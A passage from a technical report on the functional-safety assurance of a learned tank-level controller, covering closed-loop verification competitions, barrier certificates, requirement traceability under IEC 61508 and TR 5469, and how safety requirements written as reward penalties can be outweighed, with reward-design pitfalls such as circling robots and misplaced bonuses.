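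| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool proved it |

The cart controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a tool has to pass the set of states through the network 500 times. CORA succeeded only after its developers cut each dimension of the starting set to 40 percent of its original size, leaving less than 3 percent of the volume.

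In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must keep below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. The simulated runs look safe, but CORA's enclosure of the possible states grows too large to prove the requirement. JuliaReach proved it after its developers halved the range of starting speeds in each direction, leaving a quarter of the original set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, because the plant and the controller are fairly simple.

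Developers trained the docking controller by reinforcement learning, but the verification tools use only the finished parameters, the plant model and the requirement, not the reward. The same proof methods therefore apply to a policy trained with a reward function as to any other network.

Training can still affect how hard the proof is. Another benchmark has two networks that steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. Both were trained by reinforcement learning and, like the tank policy, have two hidden layers of 64 units, but one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the network trained on single points and 2 seconds to verify the one trained on sets. JuliaReach could verify only the one trained on sets.

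Developers who retrain a policy have to repeat the proof as well as the tests, but for a system of this size the proof takes only minutes of computation.

### Barrier certificates

The proofs in the table cover only a few seconds, but a barrier certificate covers unlimited time. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every bad state.
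- If B is zero or negative now, it is still so after the next step, whatever the disturbance.

Together, these conditions mean the system can never reach a bad state. For the two-neuron example, B can be the level minus a limit that depends on the valve and the timer.

| Valve | Timer | Limit (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| open | 0 | 78 |
| open | 1 | 80.5 |
| open | 2 | 83 |
| open | 3 | 85.5 |
| closed | any | 88 |

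The starting levels, up to 80 cm with the timer at 3, are below their limit of 85.5 cm. Every level above 90 cm is over its limit. While the timer runs, the limit rises by 2.5 cm per second and the level rises by at most that much. With the timer at 3, a reading above 83 cm closes the valve with the level at 88 cm or lower, and any other reading leads to a level of at most 85.5 cm. The valve reopens at 70 cm or below, well under the first limit. An assessor can check this argument without following any runs.

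For complex systems, developers often train a second network to serve as B. This network is only a candidate until a tool has checked the conditions across the whole state space. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 candidates, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all of them and found six valid and six invalid.

A related benchmark tests whether a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. Two tools settled all 80 problems, but the plant model is a network trained to imitate the quadrotor's dynamics, so the proofs apply to the real equations only as far as that model is accurate.

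### A probability bound without a plant model

Developers who have no plant model can still bound the probability of a violation. In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) start from a fairly safe base policy and record N runs. If none fails, the formula for failure-free tests from the previous section gives the bound ε. A second version allows for failed runs.

In a test on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard, about 10,000 runs gave an upper bound of 0.009 on the probability of failure, at 99.99999 percent confidence. Some runs must have failed, because 10,000 runs without a failure would have given a bound of about 0.0016.

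The new result is a bound for a second policy before anyone has tested it. Suppose that, in every state, the new policy makes no action more than α times as likely as the base policy did. Then a failing run of T steps is at most αᵀ times as likely as before:

```
ε_new = ε_base · α^T
```

This is a partial exception to the rule that retraining resets the test count, but the bound grows quickly. The robot's runs lasted up to 21 steps. With α = 1.12, the bound rose from 0.009 to about 0.1, while the average successful run shortened only slightly, from 14.0 steps to 13.7. At α = 1.25 the bound reached about 1, so it no longer excluded anything. Separate tests of 1,000 runs gave bounds of about 0.025 over the same range, which suggests that the formula is very conservative.

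A one-minute run of the tank has 60 steps, so even α = 1.05 would multiply the bound by 19. The method also relies on policies that choose actions partly at random. The frozen tank policy always picks its highest-scoring action, so with α = 1.05 the base policy would have to choose the same action at least 95 percent of the time. Cloete and colleagues assume that starting states and disturbances keep the same distribution, so the bound depends on the operational profile, as test counts do.

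### What an assessor still has to accept

A closed-loop proof depends on its plant model just as simulated tests depend on the simulator, so a valve slower than the model assumes would undermine it too. The competition includes a similar case, in which networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. For an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, three tools proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. Two of the tools also tested the case where the pilot always chooses the worst one, and found a violation.

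Timing assumptions can reverse a result too. Three tools proved that a controller acting every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into a target range in time. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously and found a violation.

Because of rounding, the network in the plant can behave differently from the one in the proof. Many tools calculate with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds each result, and the order of the operations can change the last digits. In VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers accepted a counterexample even if it met the output condition only to within 0.0001, but they did not let such a counterexample overrule another tool's proof. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 problems, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. Each of those two must therefore have reported a counterexample to at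 least one problem that α,β-CROWN reported as proved. The organisers penalised none of the three tools.

Developers can guard against rounding by proving a margin. In the two-neuron network, d is at least 3 from 85 to 90 cm, so an error of 0.0001 cannot change the decision. The developers must still bound the rounding error on the plant's own computer. Some tools account for rounding, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor. If the developers compress the parameters to fit a small controller, they have a different network and need a new proof.

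The proof tool can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. A false counterexample wastes time, but a false proof is harder to detect and could put an unsafe controller into service. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the vision-transformer benchmark, whereas α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose false proofs, because they removed most problems with known counterexamples.

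The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The lack of incorrect answers is encouraging, but an assessor would want evidence about any tool whose errors could hide a fault in a safety function. A better solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require each tool to output a proof that others can check. The assessor could then rely on a small checking program instead of a large and fast-changing verifier.

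Like a test, a correct proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. The proof for 85 to 90 cm does not cover a reading of 95 cm after a sensor fault. Someone also has to translate R2 into the tool's input language. For properties of the network alone, the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format has a formal grammar. Tools interpreted files in the old format slightly differently. The closed-loop competition still describes its requirements in plain text, so an assessor would have to compare the requirement with each tool's encoding.

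### Does this change the verdict in TR 5469?

The Bureau of Indian Standards text states that formal verification is hardly possible for a whole AI system. It lists several obstacles to verification in general, including the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and drift over time. These three obstacles do not rule out a proof for the tank policy, because R1 to R3 provide the specification, the parameters are frozen, and a proof covers every state in its region.

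Researchers had proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks seven years before the report appeared, but those proofs covered the networks alone, without a plant. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers and found that researchers mostly studied verification and safe reinforcement learning separately. The docking and obstacle benchmarks now combine the two.

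For a controller with a few inputs, a few hundred neurons and a well-understood plant, the view in TR 5469 is therefore too pessimistic. It remains reasonable for a system that steers by camera or has a plant that nobody can model accurately. Progress on verifying closed loops is slow. The tools proved essentially the same benchmarks in 2026 as in 2025, though some did so faster. Where the network is too complex to verify, developers can verify a simpler shield around it.

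## Which links in the requirements trace survive training?

After training, the tank team can still trace each hazard to R1, R2 or R3, and each requirement to its tests. They can no longer trace a requirement to the part of the controller that implements it, so they lose the usual way of deciding what to retest after a change. A proof that the policy meets R2 does not identify which part of the controller implements R2.

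### What the links are for

With forward traceability, a reviewer starts from a requirement and checks that later stages addressed it. If no code or test traces to R3, somebody dropped it. With backward traceability, the reviewer starts from a line of code or a test and looks for the requirement that justifies it. A line in the tank program that opens the inlet at midnight would have no such requirement. It may be left over from commissioning, and someone should remove or explain it. VALU3S's *Traceability Management for Safety Software* treats such leftovers as complexity that may serve no genuine requirement. NASA recommends tracing in both directions, so that developers address every requirement and build only what the requirements call for.

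Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists traceability 14 times in its tables of techniques, nine times forward and five times backward.

| Activity | Forward link | Backward link |
|---|---|---|
| Software safety requirements | System safety requirements to software safety requirements | Safety requirements to perceived safety needs |
| Architecture | Software safety requirements to architecture | Architecture to software safety requirements |
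| Detailed design | Software safety requirements to design | – |
| Module and integration tests | Design to test specifications | – |
| Integration with hardware | Integration requirements to integration tests | – |
| Validation | Software safety requirements to validation plan | Validation plan to software safety requirements |
| Modification | Software safety requirements to modification plan | Modification plan to software safety requirements |
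| Verification | Design to verification plan | Verification plan to design |
| Functional safety assessment | Assessment requirements to assessment plan | – |

VALU3S adds two backward links, from code to detailed design and from detailed design to architecture. The standard's tables don't list these links separately, but assessors still look for them. CASS (2023), a scheme that publishes templates for IEC 61508 assessments, has assessors check that the code uses the same modules, decomposition and even terms as the design, and look for evidence that the software performs no unintended functions. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the template marks the link from design to module tests as highly recommended.

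### The conflict inside TR 5469

Annex A of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, rates 13 of these 14 links as applicable to AI elements without reservation. The exception is the link from system requirements to software requirements, which is hard to make when nobody can list everything a requirement covers. If a car must detect every pedestrian, its software requirements have to cover a person in a wheelchair and many other cases that engineers may not think of.

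Clause 9.2 is much more pessimistic. According to clause 9.2.1, the training data and the loss function (the number that training minimises) replace a specification, so engineers have no individual statements to which they can trace aspects of the behaviour. Clause 9.2.2 concerns protection against separate risks. In conventional software, engineers usually design each protective measure so that it does not interfere with the others, and verify it on its own. If they add training data for protection, they cannot be sure how it changes the model and cannot test its effect separately. Data added for one risk can also weaken the protection against another. For example, the tank team might add training runs with violent surges of inflow to prevent overflow. The policy could then learn to close the valve earlier but also to switch it more often, which would risk violating R3.

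A note at the start of Annex A removes much of the conflict by limiting the annex to class I elements. Clause 6.2 places deep learning models in class II or class III. On this reading, developers can trace requirements through the library that does the multiplying and adding, while clause 9.2 is about the trained parameters.

However, parts of the annex fall outside its scope. Several rows also include comments on models, for example that coding standards are very difficult to apply to them, and the pedestrian example is a requirement on a model. A developer could therefore cite the annex to support a trace through the network, but an assessor who knows the note should not accept that.

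Eight of the 14 links connect requirements, plans and test specifications, which people still write when the controller is learned. The other six begin or end in the architecture or the design. A little of the tank policy's architecture is traceable, since the timer input is there because of R3. But no requirement explains why the hidden layers have 64 units each, and no separate part of those layers implements R2.

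Clause 9.2.1 also overstates the problem for the tank. R1 to R3 are individual statements, and the testers use them that way. The missing document is the design specification, one level below them. The clause fits a pedestrian detector better, because the labelled images may be the most precise statement anyone has of what counts as a pedestrian.

### The trace for R1 to R3

| Link | R1 | R2 | R3 | Status |
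|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard to requirement | Overflow | Overflow | Worn valve that no longer closes | Intact |
| Requirement to test | Highest level in each run | Time from 85 cm to closure | Time between switches | Intact |
| Requirement to training scenarios | Runs with the fastest inflow | Runs that cross 85 cm | Runs with rapid changes in demand | Indirect |
| Requirement to network parameters | None identifiable | None identifiable | None identifiable | Missing |
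| Behaviour to requirement | No single decision | Decisions at 151 inputs | Decisions at 6,006 inputs | Indirect |

The hazard team can write R1 to R3 before anyone decides how to build the controller, so training does not affect their link to the hazards. But training makes it easier to overlook the unwritten rule that the policy must not open the valve above 80 cm. A programmer who has to choose a reopening level will probably discover this rule, because the design needs a number and a reviewer will ask where it came from. Training a policy does not require that number, so the team should derive the rule deliberately and record it as a requirement with its own identifier, traced to R2 and R3.

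The links from requirements to tests survive training for the policy as a whole. Under CASS, assessors at SIL 3 check that a complete set of traceable verification and validation measures can match the requirements, and the team can provide one. But the team cannot provide module tests for R2 or R3, because no module in the network implements either requirement.

#### From requirements to training scenarios

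The team can record which training runs serve which requirement. For R2, it might start one run in ten at 84.9 cm with the valve open. Without such a rule, a policy that learns early to close the valve at 80 cm will rarely reach 85 cm again, so it will get little training in the situation R2 addresses.

This link is indirect because the scenarios do not determine what the policy learns. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will encode the intended behaviour for each risk. The team can test the link by training ten policies with the surge runs and ten without, each from different random starting parameters. If all of the first ten meet R1 and six of the others violate it, the surge runs probably help. But this is a statistical finding about the training method, and any single policy may be an exception. The next section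 examines how the reward weights can also break links.

#### From requirements to parameters

Even in the two-neuron network from the previous section, the switching point is not one of the parameters. The network requests closure above 83 cm, but its formula contains the numbers 80, 84, 2 and 6:

```
d = 2·max(0, x − 80) − max(0, x − 84) − 6
```

An engineer can lower the switching point to 82 cm by changing the 6 to a 4, or by changing the 80 to a 79. Neither number alone represents the requirement, but with only two neurons the engineer can work out the effect of each change. The tank policy has 128 hidden units, and most of its 4,546 parameters may affect several requirements. According to TR 5469, even networks that developers have reduced in size are too complex for anyone to understand what each parameter contributes to meeting a requirement.

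A developer cannot avoid the question by declaring the parameters to be configuration data, like the trip point in a conventional program. IEC 61508 allows configuration data to implement requirements, but the CASS template requires the permitted range and authorised combinations of such data. For a trip point, the range might be 80 to 85 cm. Nobody can give a meaningful range for the weight between two hidden units, and the team has evidence only for the complete set of parameters it tested. Protecting that set against corruption with a checksum meets another item in the template but leaves the parameters unexplained.

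#### From behaviour to requirements

The list of all 8,008 inputs lets a reviewer work backwards from the policy's decisions to the requirements. At 6,357 inputs (79 percent), R2, R3 or the derived rule about reopening determines the correct decision. If the policy makes that decision, the reviewer can name the requirement that justifies it.

At the remaining 1,651 inputs, no safety requirement applies, and training alone determines what the policy does. Suppose it opens the valve at 61.2 cm and 61.8 cm but keeps it closed at 61.5 cm. If this gap appeared in a program, a reviewer would ask the reason for it and have it removed if there was none. Here the only available reason is that training produced it. The gap does not violate R1 to R3, but it is still a function that nobody asked for, which backward traceability is meant to expose.

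The link is indirect even for the other 6,357 inputs, because the reviewer matches behaviour to requirements afterwards. A conventional trace records the purpose of each design element, and reviewers use that record when they change the element.

### Impact analysis after retraining

IEC 61508 defines impact analysis as finding out how a change to one function or component affects the others. In *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't explain how to do this. They know of products that reached the market months or even years late, or were never approved, because the analysis was inadequate. In their procedure, engineers use the trace to find the code, tests, user documents and earlier safety analyses that need to change, then assess the risks and plan the new tests. Myklebust and colleagues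 say the analysis becomes extremely difficult and costly without traceability information.

The earlier example lowered the trip point in R2 from 85 to 84 cm. In the conventional program, the trace leads to one line of code, the boundary tests, which move to 83.9, 84.0 and 84.1 cm, and two calculations. The level can rise by 5 cm before the valve closes, so it reaches at most 89 cm and R1 still holds. The level takes at least 5.6 seconds to rise from 70 to 84 cm, so R3 still cannot delay a closure. The rest of the program has not changed.

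For the learned policy, the team follows the trace to the tests, the training scenarios and the reward, and then retrains. The CASS template requires the team to identify which area of the software will change, which in this case is all of it. The template also distinguishes between verifying the changed modules, verifying the affected modules and revalidating the complete system. For a network that is a single module, all three are equivalent.

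A team may choose to revalidate everything. For the tank, the simulated tests and proofs are easy to repeat, but the ten days of physical fillings for a low-demand SIL 3 function start again after every retraining. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends planning for this during development, with a protocol listing the events that will trigger a new model and what the team will do then. For the tank, one such event might be a new customer whose demand pattern was missing from the simulator.

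For a small controller, the team can recover part of the impact analysis by comparing the decisions of the old and new policies at all 8,008 inputs. Suppose they differ at 40. An earlier simulated run that never reached any of those 40 inputs would unfold in exactly the same way under the new policy, because both policies are deterministic and have no memory. The team only has to score the recording of that run against the new R2. This does not help with the statistical count if the team retrained because of failures in the earlier random tests, since the new policy was then fitted to those tests and needs fresh ones. The comparison is also impossible for a controller with a camera, which has too many possible inputs to list.

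Under CASS, configuration management should let developers rebuild earlier versions of the software. A team can reinstall an old policy from its saved parameter file, but to rebuild it they also need the simulator version, the reward, the training scenarios, the random seeds and the exact libraries, and the training must be reproducible.

### The 4+1 principles

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) find gaps in the assurance of autonomous AI-based systems. Developers would have to close these gaps for such systems to reach an integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. They look for the causes of the gaps in the uncertainty of the assurance arguments. They propose several extensions to conventional methods and expect that combining them will narrow the gaps but not remove them.

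A well-known set of principles helps to locate such gaps in the tank policy. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, drew four principles from IEC 61508, other standards and good practice, and added one that cuts across the rest, hence "4+1":

1. Software safety requirements address the software's contribution to hazards.
2. Decomposition into more detailed requirements preserves their intent.
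3. The software satisfies the requirements.
4. Developers identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour of the software.
5. Confidence in all of this matches the software's contribution to the risk (the "+1").

Training does not prevent requirements from being valid, because Hawkins and colleagues treat the software as a black box at the requirements stage. Earlier sections covered how far tests and proofs can show that a policy satisfies those requirements.

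Decomposition is harder to judge. The tank policy has no detailed requirements below R1 to R3 that could distort their intent, but the intent can still get lost when the team translates R1 to R3 into training scenarios and a reward. Hawkins and colleagues describe how this happened with conventional software in the 1993 crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904 at Warsaw. The Airbus was meant to use its thrust reversers and spoilers only on the ground. In the software, "on the ground" meant a weight of over 12 tons on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers alone, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side on a very wet runway, with weight on one gear and a wheel that skidded on the water. Neither condition was true, so the systems did not activate, and two people died. The software met every detailed requirement, and a trace matrix could have shown every link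 in place, so an assessor should not treat an intact trace as proof of safety.

The gap is widest for hazardous behaviour that no requirement mentions. In 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth received false alerts because its software was using an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. After a restart, the software no longer treated the device as faulty. Analysts could have found this flaw by checking the design for what happens to each stored fault when the unit restarts. The tank policy has no such design decisions to check, so its developers have to search for hazardous behaviour from the outside, by falsification or with disturbances derived from a hazard analysis.

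As for confidence, learned controllers have no agreed equivalent of the techniques that IEC 61508 prescribes for each SIL.

### Tracing to data requirements

TR 5469 describes two ways to deal with the missing design. Developers can extract knowledge that people can understand from the trained model, or they can build confidence indirectly by examining how the model was developed. AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning, takes the indirect approach. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) observe in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* that developers typically replace detailed software specifications with representative data sets. Under AMLAS, developers therefore derive data requirements from the safety requirements. The University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* divides the task into showing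 that the training data are sufficient, that learning was effective and that the learned model passes verification.

Paterson and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS on an object detector for automated driving. In the earlier wheelchair example, a team could turn the safety requirement into a data requirement for a certain number of images of wheelchair users, at various distances and in varied light. An assessor can count the images and check the labels. Aviation's learning assurance similarly traces requirements through data to the verified model, and both approaches replace a missing link with two that outsiders can inspect.

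This works less well for the tank policy, which has no fixed data set. The policy generates its own experience, which changes as the policy improves. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, met this difficulty in its objectives for autonomous systems. One objective referred to "training, test and verification data", which implied supervised learning, so the club changed it to refer to training inputs when it added guidance on reinforcement learning. York has since published a version of AMLAS for reinforcement learning, which a later section covers.

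The tank team can still specify what it controls, such as starting levels, demand patterns and sensor faults. It can also have a separate team write the verification scenarios. The resulting trace shows that the policy had the opportunity to learn R2, but only tests or proofs of the finished policy can show that it did.

### Arguing from behaviour

A team can also leave the design out of the argument. Its assurance case would claim that the policy meets R1 to R3 under stated conditions, and support this with the check of all 8,008 inputs, a closed-loop proof, random tests from the operational profile and a comparison of the simulator with the plant. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues take a compatible view in *The Safety of Autonomy*, where they argue that existing safety processes remain valid but developers must supplement them where machine learning handles perception or decisions.

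According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), testing alone is insufficient for assurance. This objection does not apply to the tank case, because the list and the proof cover every state in the model, not just a sample. A camera-based controller has no such list or proof, so its case would rest on tests and the quality of the training process.

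The case also has to persuade an assessor who works from the standard. At SIL 3, the team would have to explain why it has no link from design to module tests. It could reasonably answer that it proved the property for the whole controller, which is arguably better evidence than the link would have been. The proof shows that the policy satisfies R2, but it doesn't show what else the policy does or help the next team work out what a change will affect.

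### Recovering a readable design

Distillation is one way to get a model that people can fully explain, and that could therefore count as class I. In the process the Bureau of Indian Standards text describes, developers train a simpler model on the outputs of the complex one. For the tank, the simpler model could be a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the level 84.2 cm or more?"

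Whether the tree restores the trace depends on whether the tree or the network runs the plant. Suppose the two agree at 7,988 of the 8,008 inputs, or 99.75 percent. The 20 exceptions could be the readings from 85.0 to 86.9 cm with the valve open and the timer at 3. If the tree closes the valve there and the network leaves it open, the tree meets R2 while the network violates it. A tree that only explains the network is therefore weak evidence about the network, even when they agree on nearly every input. The team could compare the two at every input, but it could just as well check the network directly.

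If the team installs the tree instead, the forward trace works again. R2, and any change to it, can be traced to the split at 84.2 cm. Backward traceability then requires a reason for every branch. The team can justify 84.2 cm as a trip point with a margin of 0.8 cm. The engineers can supply this reason after training has chosen the number, because a reviewer can still check that the reason is correct. If nobody can justify a branch, such as one that keeps the valve closed at 61.5 cm, the team can delete it and repeat the tests.

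Training then becomes a development tool, at usage level B1. The team may still benefit from the learning, for example if the tree increases throughput by reopening the valve at a higher level than a cautious engineer would have chosen. But the method suits controllers that are simple enough to read, and engineers could often have written those by hand. A tree that imitates a network with twenty sensor inputs may need thousands of branches, and a reviewer who cannot follow them is no better off than with the network's parameters.

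TR 5469 also recommends a more modest step, dividing the network into modules. The tank team could train one network to decide when to close an open valve and another to decide when to open a closed one. R2 would then trace to the closing network, but not to any specific part of it. If the team retrained only the opening network, the single-input test results for closing would remain valid. The team would still have to repeat the tests on whole runs, because reopening the valve at a different level changes how often the tank reaches 85 cm.

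## What is lost when a safety requirement becomes a reward term?

Turning a safety requirement into a reward term replaces a limit with a penalty that other rewards can offset. When an engineer writes R1 as a penalty, the training objective no longer includes the tolerable overflow probability, and the policy with the highest return allows more overflows as long as the reward for extra throughput exceeds the added penalty. Constrained and lexicographic reinforcement learning restore part of what the penalty omits, but neither guarantees that the trained policy meets R1.

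### R1 as a price

Suppose the tank team trains on one-minute runs and subtracts a penalty w from the return of each run in which the level exceeds 90 cm. If the policy overflows in a run with probability p, its expected return is:

```
expected return = expected throughput − w · p
```

The policy can deliver more liquid by keeping the tank fuller, which makes an overflow more likely. Assume that accepting an overflow probability p adds 120√p units of throughput per run, compared with never overflowing. Training then looks for the p that maximises 120√p − wp. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

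```
60/√p − w = 0,   so   √p = 60/w
```

With w = 1,000, the best policy has p = 0.0036, or about one overflow in 278 runs. If the limit in the hazard analysis is one overflow in 10,000 runs (p = 0.0001), the team needs w = 6,000.

Suppose a new customer draws more liquid at peak times, so a fuller tank becomes more valuable and the gain rises to 180√p. The team retrains with the same w = 6,000. The optimum moves to √p = 90/6,000 = 0.015, or p = 0.000225. This is more than twice the tolerable value, so the commercial change has led to a violation of the safety requirement, even though nobody edited the requirement.

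R1 requires that the level never exceed 90 cm, but no finite w makes p = 0 the optimum here, because a small enough risk always adds more reward than the penalty takes away. The reward doesn't contain 0.0001 either. It contains 6,000, which the team could calculate only because it knew the 120, and the 120 comes from the market and the pipework rather than the hazard analysis.

In practice, nobody knows the gain curve before training. Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017), in *Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safety-critical Applications*, note that developers find the size of a safety penalty by trial and error. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a search, over seven full training runs, for a penalty weight that would leave a network with half its parameters.

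They also warn that lowering a weight relaxes the requirement but "passes for hyperparameter tuning", the routine adjustment of training settings. Changing 90 cm to 92 cm in R1 requires an impact analysis under the change procedure. Lowering w from 6,000 to 5,000 raises the optimal p to 0.000144, but a developer might record the change as a training tweak.

For some trade-offs, no weight gives the right answer. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, a designer wants to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The right answer is x = π/6. If the limit is replaced by adding sin x to the objective with any weight below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. With any weight above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible.

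### Checking what risk a weight accepts

An assessor doesn't need to train a controller to work out how much risk its reward function allows. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this for nine published reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), comparing the returns for a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

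"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" estimates, for nine published reward functions, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Even under the strictest function, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would score higher by driving than by staying parked. These were research projects, and one was a racing game, but the designers probably did not intend to tolerate so many crashes.

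Suppose a run of the tank delivers about 50 units and a closed inlet delivers none. Running the plant then has the higher return whenever the expected overflow penalty, wp, is below 50. With w = 6,000, that holds for any p below 0.0083, or one overflow in 120 runs. A policy that overflows 50 times as often as the hazard analysis allows would still have a higher return than one that keeps the inlet closed. The team would need a weight of about 500,000 to make shutting down the better option at p = 0.0001.

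A heavy penalty can also stall learning early in training. The policy still causes frequent overflows at that stage, so the quickest way to improve its return may be to keep the inlet closed. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty weight and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

### Five further breaks in the trace

#### Several requirements in one sum

Training maximises only the total reward. Suppose the penalty is 6,000 for an overflow and 20 for switching the valve too soon. After retraining, early switches fall from five to three in every ten runs, while the probability of an overflow rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005 per run. On average, the early-switching term (R3) improves by 4 units per run and the overflow term (R1) worsens by 2.4, so the total reward rises even though overflows are five times as frequent.

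*A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) calls such weighted sums "semantically ambiguous" and points out that a higher return need not mean that the policy meets its specification better. The terms can also overlap. A late closure breaks R2 and may cause an overflow, which breaks R1, so changing the R2 weight also changes how strongly training discourages overflow.

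#### Discounting of late harm

With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, a penalty of 6,000 for an overflow ten minutes away counts as about 14, or 0.24 percent of its full value. The hazard analysis applies no discount, because the flood does the same damage in the tenth minute as in the first.

Discounting is a worse problem for the wear behind R3, because rapid switching may leave the valve unable to close weeks later, and a penalty even one hour away keeps only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its value. If the team penalised the eventual valve failure instead of each early switch, the penalty would have virtually no effect on training. Knox and colleagues found that nearly all the driving papers discounted future rewards because it helps training, although rewards should normally count equally throughout a trip with a definite end.

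#### Proxy measurements

R1 limits the true liquid level, but developers often calculate the penalty from the sensor reading. Suppose foam makes the sensor read 3 cm low during fast filling. At a true level of 92 cm, the reading is 89 cm and no penalty applies. Training would then favour fast filling near the top of the tank, because the penalty misses violations there.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately introduced faults of this kind. In one, a simulated running robot earned extra reward for lowering its front end at speed, to imitate a failing motion sensor. In another, a standard learning algorithm trained a four-legged robot with a corrupted bonus. The robot performed worse on the true task than one trained without the bonus.

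#### Bonuses that serve no requirement

To speed up learning, an engineer might add a bonus of 5 units for every on-time closure at 85 cm. A policy can collect this bonus repeatedly by letting the level climb to 85 cm as often as possible. Each closure satisfies R2, so the R2 tests pass, but the safety function has to act far more often. R2 requires a closure if the level reaches 85 cm, and none of the requirements includes a goal of more closures.

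Knox and colleagues found bonuses for a means to the goal, such as staying near the centre of the lane, in at least 13 of 19 papers on learned driving. One paper penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically that even a slight reward for a means can cause severe misalignment. This can happen when the policy can rarely reach the goal but can often reach the means.

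#### Imperfect optimisation

The calculation with w = 6,000 assumes that training finds the best policy. At that weight, a policy with p = 0.0001 earns a net 0.60 units per run from taking risks, after the penalty, while one with p = 0.0002 earns 0.50. The second policy overflows twice as often as the hazard analysis allows but earns only 0.10 units less per run.

Because the penalty is large and rare, the average return is also noisy. The team would need about a million runs of each policy just to reduce the typical sampling error to the size of that difference. Training could easily end with the wrong policy, and the team couldn't tell from the training log.

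### Reward hacking in control tasks

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high reward through a loophole instead of doing the intended task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition under which a reward is hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward. One of the paper's examples is a drone that earns reward for radio coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

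In an early documented case from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because each lap earned reward on the stretch towards the goal. Brown University (2024) lecture slides describe a similar problem with a robot footballer, in which a bonus for reaching the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring.

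*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning. It separates cases where the reward was flawed from cases where the system broke a constraint that its developers thought the environment enforced. The tank bonus for closures belongs to the first group. The second group would include a policy that exploits a simulator error, such as a drain that runs too fast when the valve switches at a certain moment.

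Knox and colleagues object that using terms like "hacking" unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward. Functional safety supports their view, because a wrong reward is a specification mistake and the behaviour it causes is a systematic failure.

The team also suggests a test for loopholes. They take a recorded run with an unwanted behaviour, edit it as little as possible to remove the behaviour, and calculate the return for both versions. If a tank run with six visits to 85 cm scores higher than the same run edited to have one, the reward has a loophole. The test needs no access to the network, so reviewers could apply it to the reward as they would to any specification. However, they can only use it once somebody has noticed the unwanted behaviour.

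### Potential-based shaping

Some reward bonuses can help training without changing which policies are best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified the form of these bonuses and traced several known reward-shaping failures to bonuses that did not have that form.

Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* use the example of a bicycle on a short track. Each step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding 3 points for every step towards the goal makes a forward step worth 2 and a backward step −1, so riding forward and back earns 1 point each time and can continue forever. If a backward step also loses an extra 3 points, the same loop earns 2 − 4 = −2, as it did without the bonus.

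In general, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the change in potential at each step:

```
F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)
```

The proof follows from adding up these payments over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with a discount factor γ below 1 and a bounded potential:

```
[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …  =  −Φ(s₀)
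```

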